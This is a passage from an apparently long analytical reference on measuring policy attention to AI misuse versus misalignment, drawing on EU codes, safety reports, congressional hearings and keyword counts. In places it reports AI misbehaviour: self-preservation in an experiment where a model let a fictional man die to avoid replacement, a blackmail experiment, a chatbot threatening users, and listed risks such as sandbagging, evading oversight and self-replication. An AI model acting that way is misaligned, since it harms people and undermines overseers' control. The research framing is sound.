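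Alignment is at the top of Franklin's ranking, and its lead over security comes from instruments other than the companies' policies, including the EU AI Act. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each score the same on alignment and control as on security and conflict, so they raise both averages. Without them, the other 19 instruments average about 0.9 on alignment and 0.6 on security. Removing OpenAI's policy as well would leave at least 0.8 for alignment and 0.5 for security, because that policy scores 2.0 on security and no instrument scores above 2.3 on anything.

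The "security and conflict" category also differs from misuse. One of the risks that Franklin found almost nobody covering is "autonomous escalation protocols", which seems to refer to military systems drawing states into war. If it is one of four risks in the security group and scores zero, the other three average 0.97, and most of alignment's lead disappears. Disinformation, which is misuse, presumably belongs to a separate group on information, with an average of 0.62. The EU AI Act may score 0.5 partly because it does not apply to AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

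"Alignment and control" is in turn broader than AI pursuing its own goals. Franklin's 21 instruments also barely cover monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals from its overseers, though such monitoring is about as close to the core of misalignment as a policy provision could get. The group's high average must therefore come in large part from more general provisions on testing and oversight.

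Some of the state reports recommend human oversight. Georgia's committee recommended keeping a human "in the loop" in sensitive sectors, New Jersey's wanted people to stay actively involved when agencies use generative AI, and Washington's asked for appropriate human oversight. Migineishvili and colleagues don't count these recommendations as attention to misalignment, because the committees never said that an AI system might pursue goals of its own. Franklin's rubric gives 2 points for recommended practices, and these might well earn points under "control". The same 18 reports could therefore score zero on misalignment in Migineishvili and colleagues' study and fairly well under Franklin's rubric.

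Nobody has yet applied both schemes to the same documents to see how much of the gap comes from the categories. Until someone does, each result is best read as a description of its corpus. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives a similar warning about its own map, saying that the patterns reflect the priorities and conventions of mostly federal US documents.

Franklin's kind of corpus is in principle more useful for testing the crowding-out claim, because the people who write rules for frontier AI have to divide their attention between misuse and misalignment. A committee on the state workforce would not weigh nerve agents against scheming models. The rules for frontier AI do give misalignment some attention, but scoring 21 instruments once can't show whether that attention has fallen.

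### One document, four ratios

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how much measured attention to misuse and misalignment can vary within a single document. According to CSET, the European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

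An appendix specifies four "systemic risks" that these companies must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Every definition except the one for loss of control refers to "enabling" harm, which implies that a person or group carries it out. Misuse therefore outnumbers misalignment 3 to 1 among the named risks.

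Counting words gives nearly the same answer. The definition of loss of control has 46 words, while the three misuse definitions have 157 in total (44 for weapons, 47 for cyber offence and 66 for manipulation), so the ratio of misuse to loss of control is 3.4. Manipulation is the least certain of the three to count as misuse, since a misaligned system might also manipulate people for its own ends. Leaving it out lowers the ratio to 2 by either method.

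The preceding appendix reverses the order. It lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, such as a model's capabilities and tendencies and the way a company releases it. On a strict reading, four of them concern misuse:

- offensive cyber capabilities
- capabilities for acquiring weapons
- safeguards that an attacker can remove
- the number and motivation of malicious actors

Seven concern misalignment:

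- misalignment with human intent
- misalignment with human values
- resistance to changes in its goals, or power-seeking
- collusion with other AI systems
- the ability to reason about itself
- the ability to evade oversight
- the ability to replicate itself

The other 26 items are general, like the number of users, or could count as either misuse or misalignment, like the ability to deceive. A second reader would surely classify a few items differently, but misuse would catch up with misalignment only if that reader counted several of the doubtful items as misuse.

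| Unit of count | Misuse | Misalignment or loss of control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Named systemic risks | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Words in their definitions | 157 | 46 | 3.4 |
| Listed sources of risk | 4 | 7 | 0.6 |

The lists differ because some describe outcomes and others describe causes. Lists of outcomes have many entries for misuse, which is easily divided by the harm people do with a model. Misalignment leads to one broad outcome, loss of control, but it can involve many tendencies and abilities, and these appear in lists of causes. A study will therefore tend to find more attention to misuse if it counts named harms, and more to misalignment if it counts warning signs.

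Franklin's method would not show misuse's 3 to 1 lead over misalignment. All four risks carry the same duties, so they would presumably get the same score, and the average of the three misuse scores would equal the single misalignment score.

Named risks are probably the best of the four units for judging what the code requires of companies. For each one, a company must write scenarios, define risk tiers, evaluate the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm. If every risk took equal effort, loss of control would account for a quarter of the work.

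The actual division of attention may be more even, because some duties address both misuse and misalignment. The security rules require background checks on employees who could steal a model's weights, as well as sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to stop the model from copying itself out. Evaluators must also guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests, including tests of whether they can help someone build a weapon. Word counts can't show how much of this work goes to each problem, though budgets, such as the one for the EU's tender on AI safety, come closer.

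## Hearings and public statements by legislators

Legislators voice some concerns in hearings, speeches and interviews before anyone has turned them into a rule. Counting these statements might therefore detect attention to misalignment earlier than counting laws and codes of practice does. Most of the evidence comes from the US Congress. At a hearing, a congressional committee listens to a prepared statement from each invited witness, then gives each member a few minutes, often five, to ask questions.

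### Witnesses, statements, questions and minutes

The number of witnesses who raise a risk depends mostly on whom the committee invited, which is largely up to the majority party. Counting statements favours people who talk at length, mainly the witnesses, along with the chair and the senior member of the minority, who also make opening statements. Measuring speaking time has the same bias, and because witnesses answer within a member's five minutes, a long answer can use up the time for the next question. Counting questions favours members who ask many short ones over a member who spends three minutes on a preamble. Counting each member at most once per subject avoids most of these problems, but it gives a passing remark the same weight as five minutes of cross-examination.

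Committee members' statements matter more than witnesses' testimony for measuring policy attention. Testimony from an AI company shows what a committee heard, which may not be what it cared about. A study should count members' and witnesses' statements separately, then check whether members ask about what witnesses have just told them.

Legislators don't always ask questions to get information. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) gives the example "Isn't it true that your agency failed to act?", which is an accusation. A coder who skips the remarks leading up to a question will miss much of what the legislator wanted to say.

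*C-QUERI* is a dataset of 16,130 congressional hearings, which a program split into 3.3 million utterances (an utterance is everything one person says before someone else speaks). Its transcripts were collected in April 2022, before ChatGPT, so it can't be used to measure how much attention legislators now pay to AI misuse and misalignment, but it shows how well the automatic approach works. Rudra and colleagues checked 5,000 utterances by hand and found 302 errors, or 6%. The rate was 15% for the most recent Congress in the dataset. Most of the errors merged separate utterances, which can attribute a witness's words to a member of Congress. A second program, which labels utterances as questions or answers, correctly labeled only 291 of 379 questions.

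Official transcripts come out between two months and two years after the hearing. A yearly count made before they are all out will therefore show a false drop in the latest year for both misuse and misalignment.

### Six Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the 15 hours of testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them by theme, and reported three ideas that witnesses from technology companies often put forward and senators took up.

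One theme is that AI will bring enormous benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he hoped for tools that could one day help cure cancer, though current systems couldn't. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Another theme is that AI is inevitable, which led Blumenthal to dismiss the idea of a pause in development because it wouldn't happen. Leach calls the remaining theme AI nationalism, the idea that American companies build technology that carries American values and that heavy regulation would put the country's lead at risk.

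Thematic studies are good for tracing an idea from witness to senator, but researchers need to check the order of the hearings. Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's William Dally that the AI genie is out of the bottle with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same metaphor. Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony.

The paper's methods section gives the number of people who testified as 21, but a later passage says that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen". The appendix lists 21 names, so 21 is right. Eight of them have "tech industry" as their only label. Adding two professors whom Leach labels as both academia and industry makes ten, which is 48% of 21, whereas "ten of sixteen" is 63%. The industry share reaches 62% only if the count also includes one AI ethics researcher and two people whom Leach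 labels as formerly in the industry. The abstract's statement that participants "overwhelmingly" represent the technology industry is too strong.

None of the three themes is a risk, but this doesn't mean that the senators ignored risks. Leach was looking for shared ideas that serve the industry's interests, and doesn't report how many passages fell under each theme or under none. Misuse and misalignment might have filled half of the 15 hours or hardly any of them. The quotations show only that both came up in some form. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be a couple of years away, and one of the six hearings was entirely about election deepfakes. Measuring the proportions would require coding every passage against a fixed list of subjects.

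### Scoring every member of Congress

An analysis from January 2026 did use fixed scores and covered all of Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored each member on three things: how seriously they take artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), how much they worry about AI as a risk to humanity, and how far competition with China drives their views.

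Claude found no substantial quotes for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roughly 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously, with no clear split between the parties, although most of those with the highest existential risk scores were Democrats. A focus on China was common in both parties. On the China scale, a score of 50 means that a member cites China among other reasons, and 100 means that China is the only reason. The scale therefore measures how exclusive the concern is, and is a poor measure of how often the member raises it.

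Taking AGI seriously is also a poor measure of concern about misalignment. The published list has 21 names, each with a short comment. According to the comments, seven of the 21 are mainly interested in winning a race, usually against China, and show little or no concern about safety. Eleven are concerned about safety, and three are partial or doubtful cases.

The analysis has no score for misuse, so it can't produce a ratio of misuse to misalignment. Its score for existential risk doesn't isolate misalignment, because a legislator may fear that terrorists will use AI to threaten humanity. The analysis lists Senator Mike Rounds as somewhat concerned about safety, but the supporting quote is about "bad guys" using AI to create pandemics, which is plainly misuse.

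The scores are also noisy, as the author acknowledges. The author spot-checked them and compared many of the quotes with their sources, finding at least one small mistake, but had no second scorer and no human ratings to compare the scores with. A member without quotes may have said nothing about AI, or their statements may be hard to find online. Old statements count as much as new ones, so Representative Dan Crenshaw is on the list because of a 2023 podcast. The evidence for including Representative Jill Tokuda is very limited, and the quote given for her is a single question from a June 2025 hearing. The list could easily be wrong about individual members, but the finding that few members talk seriously about AGI would probably hold even if the scores contained a good deal of error.

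### One hearing, counted by hand

The hearing at which Tokuda spoke is short enough for one person to code in full. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held the hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), on 25 June 2025, and the transcript covers 100 minutes. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Sixteen members attended, and 14 asked questions.

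The counts below are this reference's own, and no second coder has checked them. The unit is a member's turn to ask questions, including the remarks between questions but leaving out the answers. One turn can count towards several subjects, but only once towards each. The rules are:

- **Misuse:** the member speaks of a person, group or government deliberately using AI for a specific harmful act, such as a cyberattack, disinformation or political repression. Ordinary military use doesn't count.
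- **Loss of control:** the member speaks of an AI system acting against the wishes of the people in charge of it, or escaping their control.
- **Competition with China:** the member speaks of the AI race, or of China as a rival or threat in AI.

The table also applies these rules to the opening statements.

| Part of the hearing | Speakers | Competition with China | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
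| Members' questions | 14 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Members' opening statements | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Witnesses' opening statements | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Members asked about loss of control twice as often as about misuse. Raja Krishnamoorthi brought up an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models let a fictional man die to avoid being replaced. Neal Dunn asked about Anthropic's blackmail experiment and whether his own computer could turn on him. Nathaniel Moran worried that AI systems able to do their own research would solve problems in ways people can't control. Tokuda asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of their own systems. On misuse, André Carson asked about information warfare and Zach Nunn about AI-accelerated cyberattacks.

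Five more turns are borderline mentions of misuse. Krishnamoorthi showed that the Chinese model DeepSeek would write a blog post promoting anorexia. Darin LaHood mentioned deepfakes as something that states regulate. Dunn asked about Chinese AI with a "sleeper mode", Seth Moulton feared what adversaries would do with autonomous weapons, and Ashley Hinson said that China was weaponising American technology. Counting all five raises misuse to seven turns and the ratio of misuse to misalignment to 1.75, so which risk gets more turns depends on how strictly the coder defines misuse.

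The choice of unit affects the count nearly as much. Both members who made opening statements, Krishnamoorthi and the chairman, John Moolenaar, spoke in them about China using AI for censorship or repression. If everything members said that morning counts, four raised misuse and four raised loss of control. A count limited to the questions themselves would exclude Moran, because he asked how to benefit from automated research while keeping China from doing the same. A count of spoken answers would miss Tokuda, who ran out of time and asked for written answers.

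Even the official transcript could mislead an automatic count, because it wrongly attributes one answer about overseas data centres to Dusty Johnson, the member who had asked the question. A keyword search would also do badly, because no member used the word "misuse" in a question. Hinson said "weaponize" instead, and Beall thanked Hinson for using that word.

A ratio of 0.5 is far below the 2.9 calculated from Hung and colleagues' data on federal documents, but the choice of witnesses probably explains part of the gap. All 14 questioners asked Clark at least one question, and his company had published the two experiments that Krishnamoorthi and Dunn asked about. The committee would presumably have heard more about pandemics if it had invited a virologist. But the testimony didn't fully determine what members asked about. Clark warned about biological weapons and Beall about incurable viruses,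 and no member asked about either. On loss of control, only Tokuda cited a witness's testimony, while Dunn cited Clark's newsletter and Krishnamoorthi cited research that Anthropic had released the week before.

China came up in 12 of the 14 turns, loss of control in four, and misuse in two. A focus on China is expected from a committee on the Chinese Communist Party, but it means that misuse was not the main topic competing with loss of control for these members' time. All four members who raised loss of control also raised China. Because China came up in nearly every turn, about 3.4 of the four would be expected to raise it by chance, so the overlap is not evidence that rivalry with China either helps or hinders interest in loss of control.

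*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, quoted the same hearing accurately but selectively. It mentioned seven of the 14 questioners, including all four who raised loss of control but neither of the two who clearly raised misuse, so a count based on its quotations would have found no clear case of misuse. The article described the hearing as very "AGI-pilled" and quoted Johnson's remark that the testimony must have "scared the hell out of" many members. In the transcript, Johnson goes straight on to say that America has to win the race, and later asks whether too much attention to safety could slow it down. The article did acknowledge that the hearing was mostly about beating China.

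News reports of later events have the same limitation. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reproduces an article about a House roundtable in April 2026. Members' worries ranged from AI-generated pornography to energy use, and Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". John McGuire feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let US forces take lethal action. That fits the definition of misalignment, but most people who worry about misalignment have other scenarios in mind.

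### Parliaments outside the United States

Researchers have studied AI debates in the British and European parliaments, but mostly to answer other questions. The largest project, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), draws on 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the House of Commons and the US House of Representatives, from January 2023 to April 2026. A deliberately broad word list picked out 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, and a language model then identified those about AI and work. Speeches matching the word list rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of these connected with work rose from 18% to 34%.

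These figures are a real example of a share falling while the amount grows. Misuse and misalignment belong mostly to the AI speeches that are not about work. Those speeches fell from 82% to 66% of the AI total but grew from about 0.87% to 1.13% of everything said in the 33 parliaments. The percentages are approximate because the word list also picks up some speeches that have little to do with AI.

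Chueri and Törnberg didn't code for misuse or misalignment, but their method would suit the task. They compared the model with human coders on 728 speeches, while the pilot for the federal classification used six documents. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.95 on the main set of 538 speeches and 0.68 on 190 speeches picked for their difficulty. Coding the 19,411 speeches with new questions about misuse and misalignment would give a ratio of the two by year, country and party. The ratio would cover only plenary debates in lower or single chambers, which leaves out committee hearings and the House of Lords.

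In Britain's case, leaving out the House of Lords is a significant omission. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for members, has published one with a section on autonomous AI and loss of control. The briefing shows what staff thought members might need, but finding out whether members used it would require counting speeches. Such counts can also depend heavily on the parliamentary calendar, as older British data show. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* found a burst of activity in 2018 and traced much of it to a debate on a Lords committee's report. "AI" had also become a fashionable term, and many politicians mentioned it only in passing.

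*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares how members of the European Parliament framed AI between 2014 and 2024 with debates in the US, Singapore and Switzerland. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) analyses hearings of the Parliament's special committee on AI, but only for what members said about bias and regulation.

A study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer comes closest to measuring change. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports their finding that the Parliament's narratives about AI stayed much the same from 2020 to 2024, even after the launch of ChatGPT. A narrative here means a pattern of heroes, beneficiaries and solutions, such as the belief that coordinated regulation can govern AI effectively. That pattern could stay the same while the danger in the story changed from hackers to runaway systems,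 so the finding doesn't show whether attention shifted between misuse and misalignment.

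## When the words for a risk change

No member used the word "misuse" in a question at the House hearing of June 2025, but a reader of the transcript can tell which questions were about it. Reading several years of official papers that closely would take far longer, so researchers who want to measure a trend are tempted to have a program count keywords instead.

### How a keyword count goes wrong

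A keyword count needs a corpus sorted by date and a list of words or phrases. A program converts the text to a standard form, usually lower case, finds exact matches, and counts the matches or the documents with at least one match. Dividing each year's total by that year's number of documents keeps a growing corpus from looking like growing interest. The method takes little effort and, unlike human coders, always gives the same result for the same texts.

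Its weakness is that it counts a word when the researcher wants to count an idea. Vocabulary drift is a change over time in the words people use for the same idea. Suppose that 60 documents discuss AI systems pursuing their own goals in one year and 90 do so in the next, and that each document uses only one of two terms:

| Documents using | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Misalignment" | 50 | 30 | −40% |
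| "Loss of control" | 10 | 60 | +500% |
| Either term | 60 | 90 | +50% |

A researcher who counted only "misalignment" would report a 40% fall in attention when it had risen by 50%. This happens because recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, drops from 83% (50 of 60) to 33% (30 of 90). If there are no false matches, the count equals the number of relevant documents multiplied by recall. The number of relevant documents was multiplied by 1.5 and recall by 0.4, so the count was multiplied by 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A search that found only a third of the documents in both years would correctly show a 50% rise, because low recall doesn't distort the trend if it stays constant.

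The same error distorts measures of relative attention. If 120 documents mention misuse in each year, the true ratio of misuse to misalignment falls from 2.0 to 1.3, but the keyword ratio rises from 2.4 to 4.0. Someone relying on the keyword ratio would see signs that misuse was crowding out misalignment, when misalignment was actually catching up.

Searching for both terms solves the problem in this example but may bring in false matches. If another 30 documents a year use "loss of control" for cars and aircraft, the combined count rises from 90 to 120 (33%) instead of from 60 to 90 (50%). Precision, the share of matches that are about the idea, therefore matters as well as recall.

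### The official words, 2023 to 2026

Real official texts did not start with "misalignment" and later drop it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It contains neither "misalignment" nor "loss of control". It uses "misuse" twice and "issues of control" twice, so a reader would score the two risks equally, but a search for "misuse" and "misalignment" would find two uses of the first and none of the second.

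At the next summit, ministers agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024). Its passage on severe risks describes models that could "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without approval.

The interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, came out the same month. Its section "Loss of control" discusses AI systems that achieve their objectives in unintended ways or seek power, but never uses the word "misalignment". The full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), kept the heading, added "misalignment" to the section's key definitions, and placed it at the centre of most discussions of loss of control. The 2026 edition also uses both terms. In this series, then, "misalignment"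 was added alongside "loss of control" rather than replaced by it. Counting uses of "misalignment" in these sections would wrongly suggest that attention to the risk began in January 2025.

"Loss of control" has become a common term in law. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found it in California's Senate Bill 53, in the EU's code of practice, and in a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on "Loss-of-control risk assessment", which a search for the phrase without hyphens would miss.

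Members of Congress use a wider vocabulary. According to Transformer, Jill Tokuda spoke in June 2025 of "artificial superintelligence", while Raja Krishnamoorthi wanted a law requiring artificial general intelligence to be "aligned with human values". By September 2026, the words had become more dramatic. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, quotes Hawley on "AI models going rogue" and reports that Ted Lieu wanted to require a "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the development of "super intelligence" (two words). The article also mentions fears of developers "losing control" of their models. Although the article is almost entirely about AI safety, a search for "misalignment", "loss of control" or "superintelligence" would find nothing in it.

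These words are not exact synonyms. "Rogue" describes what a system does, and "superintelligence" describes how capable it is. A bill to ban superintelligence may well be about loss of control, but it could also be about jobs or who would own such a system, so classifying it requires reading its text.

### A cause and an outcome

The EU code treats misalignment as a cause and loss of control as an outcome. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's definition of loss of control, in which people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition then lists misalignment as one of eight possible sources, which also include deception and self-replication.

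Some of the other routes to loss of control don't involve misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a person might deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, which would be misuse if the aim was to do harm. Stix and colleagues add what they call pure malfunctions, which could occur even if researchers solved alignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI could disrupt society enough for people to lose control without any AI system gaining it. Misalignment can also occur without loss of control. The 2026 safety report gives the example of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them. Nobody had intended the chatbot to do this, but it remained under human control.

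In the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, "loss of control" does replace "misalignment". Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that "pursues goals that are different from those intended" by its designers or operators, which is almost exactly what misalignment means. The definition also includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. It ends with a condition about harm to humanity, but the grammar doesn't make clear whether that condition applies to the whole list or only to the last item. If it applies only to the last item, a chatbot that ignores an instruction is a case of loss of control. Stix and colleagues propose a scheme in which an event that people can easily contain is only a "deviation".

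A coder can therefore count "loss of control" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as misalignment with some confidence. In the EU code, the phrase is a proxy for misalignment, and in a paper about officials relying too heavily on software, it probably doesn't indicate misalignment.

A phrase can also stay in use while its meaning changes. The 2024 interim report described a society that could no longer meaningfully constrain AI agents, partly because of pressure to delegate decisions to them. The 2026 edition limits its section to "active" loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight. A footnote refers readers to another section for the "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI so much that their control erodes. A count of "loss of control" headings would show no change between the two editions, although the subject had narrowed.

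### Matches that mean something else

Other industries used "loss of control" long before AI policy did. Stix and colleagues found it applied to a car swerving off its intended path, an aircraft leaving its flight path, an adversary taking over a nuclear or autonomous weapon, and unauthorised access to personal data. These meanings are especially troublesome in a corpus of AI policy, which includes rules on driverless cars, drones and military systems. The US defence acts that make up much of AGORA are likely to contain them. For example, an enemy hijacking an armed drone is a loss of control in the military sense, and a search that treats the phrase as a sign of misalignment would count it, even though it is a security threat caused by a hostile person.

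"Alignment" is a worse search term because officials often write about the alignment of national rules with international standards, or of spending with priorities. "Misalignment" is somewhat better, though economists also use it to describe incentives.

"Autonomy" can refer to opposite things. The interim report uses the phrase "autonomous general-purpose AI systems" for systems that act with little human involvement. The 2026 report has a section called "Risks to human autonomy", about people losing the ability to think and choose for themselves. Neither earlier edition has a heading with the word "autonomy", so counting headings that contain it would wrongly suggest new interest in autonomous AI, when the added material is about AI companions and weakened critical thinking.

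Even a term with a legal definition, such as "systemic risk", can mean different things in different documents. The EU code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, but the 2026 report treats it as a risk from malfunctions and uses "systemic risks" for those that arise from how AI changes society, such as effects on jobs. The report's glossary notes that the AI Act uses the term differently.

### Drift in the words for misuse

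The headings of the three safety reports changed more for misuse than for loss of control:

| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole category | Malicious use risks | Risks from malicious use | Risks from malicious use |
| Weapons | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Hacking | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
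| Public opinion | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Control | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |

A search for "misuse" would find the Bletchley Declaration but none of the headings in the report that the Bletchley summit commissioned. A search of the headings for "dual use" would wrongly suggest that concern about biological weapons vanished after 2024, because the later heading uses plainer words.

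"Dual use" is also a poor sign of misuse because it describes technology that has both beneficial and harmful uses. A document on export licences or research funding can use the term without discussing anyone's harmful intentions. NIST's guidance on dual-use foundation models is about misuse, but the word "misuse" in its title is better evidence of that than "dual-use".

"Security" is the most ambiguous of these words. The 2026 report's glossary defines the security of an AI system as its resilience to interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. It defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunctions. By these definitions, stopping a chatbot from helping a terrorist is a matter of safety, though ministers and defence officials would more naturally call it security.

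### The British institute's new name

On 14 February 2025, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Anyone who equates "safety" with misalignment and "security" with misuse will see the change of name as a public shift from one risk to the other.

The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives some support to that reading. Its examples of serious risks are all misuse, and are the same as those in the letter by Peter Kyle, the technology secretary. It announces a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and doesn't mention AI systems acting against people's intentions. But the subjects it rules out are bias and freedom of speech, which are neither misuse nor misalignment. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

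Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". In both the statement and a letter of the same day, he cited the 2025 safety report's warning about risks from the models themselves. The report had used "misalignment" for the main source of these risks, but Kyle's paraphrase omitted the term.

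Outside observers disagreed about what the new name meant. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who thought the government appeared to be pivoting from safety to national security. AI Now, another research institute, saw a turn towards using advanced AI in defence. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a policy database, describes a "broader mandate" that covers both safety and security. (It also dates the renaming to January 2025, a month too early.) A coder relying only on these descriptions could record the renaming as either narrowing or widening the institute's work.

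The name is decent evidence of how ministers wanted to present the institute, but poor evidence of what its staff do. Official assurances of continuity don't settle the question, because ministers would have given them whether or not the work changed. The institute did add a criminal misuse team, but that doesn't show that another risk lost staff. In July 2025, the government announced a fund of over £15 million for alignment research under the institute's leadership (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*), which nobody would have predicted from the name. The name could still slowly affect the work by influencing who applies for jobs and which ministries ask for help, but this would show up in staff and budgets.

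The renaming also changes word counts even if the topics under discussion stay the same. Suppose that each year 40 government documents name the institute and another 30 discuss "AI safety" without naming it. If the first group uses the phrase only in the institute's name, the number of documents containing "AI safety" falls from 70 to 30 after the renaming. The announcement itself uses "misuse" three times, each time in the new team's name. A careful count should exclude the names of organisations and teams.

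### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to build the word list around a concept. The researcher defines the concept, collects the phrases people have used for it in every period, and searches each year's documents for all of them. Searching for newer phrases only in recent documents would create an artificial rise in measured attention.

As a small test, the table lists nine passages already discussed, all about AI systems escaping or resisting human direction. The last two columns show whether an exact search would find them.

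| Date | Text | Wording | "Misalignment" | "Loss of control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "issues of control" | No | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | "evade human oversight" | No | No |
| May 2024 | Interim report, section on control | "loss of control" | No | Yes |
| Jan 2025 | 2025 report, section on control | Both terms | Yes | Yes |
| Feb 2025 | Kyle's letter | "from the models themselves" | No | No |
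| July 2025 | EU code, definition | Both terms | Yes | Yes |
| July 2025 | Announcement of the alignment fund | "misaligned" | No | No |
| Feb 2026 | 2026 report, section on control | Both terms | Yes | Yes |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, section title | "loss-of-control" | No | No |

A search for "misalignment" finds three of the nine passages, and "loss of control" finds four, including the same three. Ignoring hyphens adds the Singapore title. Searching for any word that begins with "misalign" adds the announcement of the alignment fund, which uses "alignment" throughout but never "misalignment". Including "alignment" adds the Bletchley Declaration, but also brings in irrelevant papers on aligning national standards. Finding the Seoul statement would require a word like "oversight", which appears in a huge number of documents about AI. No sensible list of search terms would find Kyle's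 letter. These passages were chosen for their varied wording, so recall in a normal corpus is probably better than four in nine, but the trade-off between better recall and more irrelevant results would be similar.

An alternative is to have people or language models code documents by meaning, using questions that can avoid the disputed words. Slattery and colleagues say existing classifications use similar terms inconsistently. They also coded each risk in their repository by whether a human or an AI system causes it and whether the outcome is intentional. Under this scheme, misuse is harm that a human causes intentionally, whatever a document calls it. Misalignment is harder to isolate. The repository attributes 41% of its risks to AI systems and 39% to humans, but the AI group also includes systems that are merely biased or unreliable, so a coder would need a further question about the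 system's goals.

Coders read old documents with hindsight. Someone who reads the Bletchley Declaration in 2026 knows how officials later used the idea of "issues of control", and might see misalignment in a 2023 sentence whose writer was thinking about audits. A language model trained on the later debate could make the same mistake. Shuffling the documents and hiding their dates would keep coders from applying different standards to different years, but it would not remove the hindsight.

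A compromise that takes less work is to keep the keyword count and correct it. Coders read a random sample from each year to estimate the search's precision and recall. The researcher then multiplies the count by precision and divides by recall. In the worked example, precision is 100%, so the corrected figures are 50/0.83 = 60 and 30/0.33 = 90, which match the true numbers. However, the sample must be large when few documents mention the risk. In the US federal corpus, 5.6% of documents mention misalignment, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about six such documents, too few to tell a recall of 83% from one of 60%.

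If the coding rules change partway through a study, researchers need to recode the old texts with the new rules. If a language model does the coding, the same version of the model should code the texts from every year. Recoding is tedious but possible for documents that still exist in their original form, which web pages often don't. The UK government last updated its page for the Bletchley Declaration in February 2025, and the page now includes a note that New Zealand joined in October 2024. That note is harmless, but a bigger revision would put later vocabulary into a document dated 2023, so researchers need archived copies.

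None of these methods can decide what "loss of control" ought to include, so a study should report its results under more than one definition. The contents pages of the three safety reports show how much this can matter. The page counts below are this reference's own, based on where each section starts:

| Edition | Malicious use | Loss of control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 6 pages | 3 pages | 2.0 |
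| January 2025 | 26 pages | 10 pages | 2.6 |
| February 2026 | 26 pages | 8 pages | 3.3 |

Independent experts wrote these reports, so the figures measure government attention only indirectly. Because sections can start partway down a page, the true value of the first ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.5. By these counts, the ratio of misuse to loss of control has risen with each edition. The counts leave out the 2026 edition's seven-page section on human autonomy, which discusses some passive loss of control. Adding it brings the loss-of-control total to 15 pages and lowers the 2026 ratio from 3.3 to 1.7, the lowest of the three. Most of that section is about overreliance and AI companions, so 3.3 is the better figure for misalignment. For loss of control in the broad sense, the 2026 ratio is somewhere between 1.7 and 3.3, and whether the trend is up or down depends on the exact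 value.

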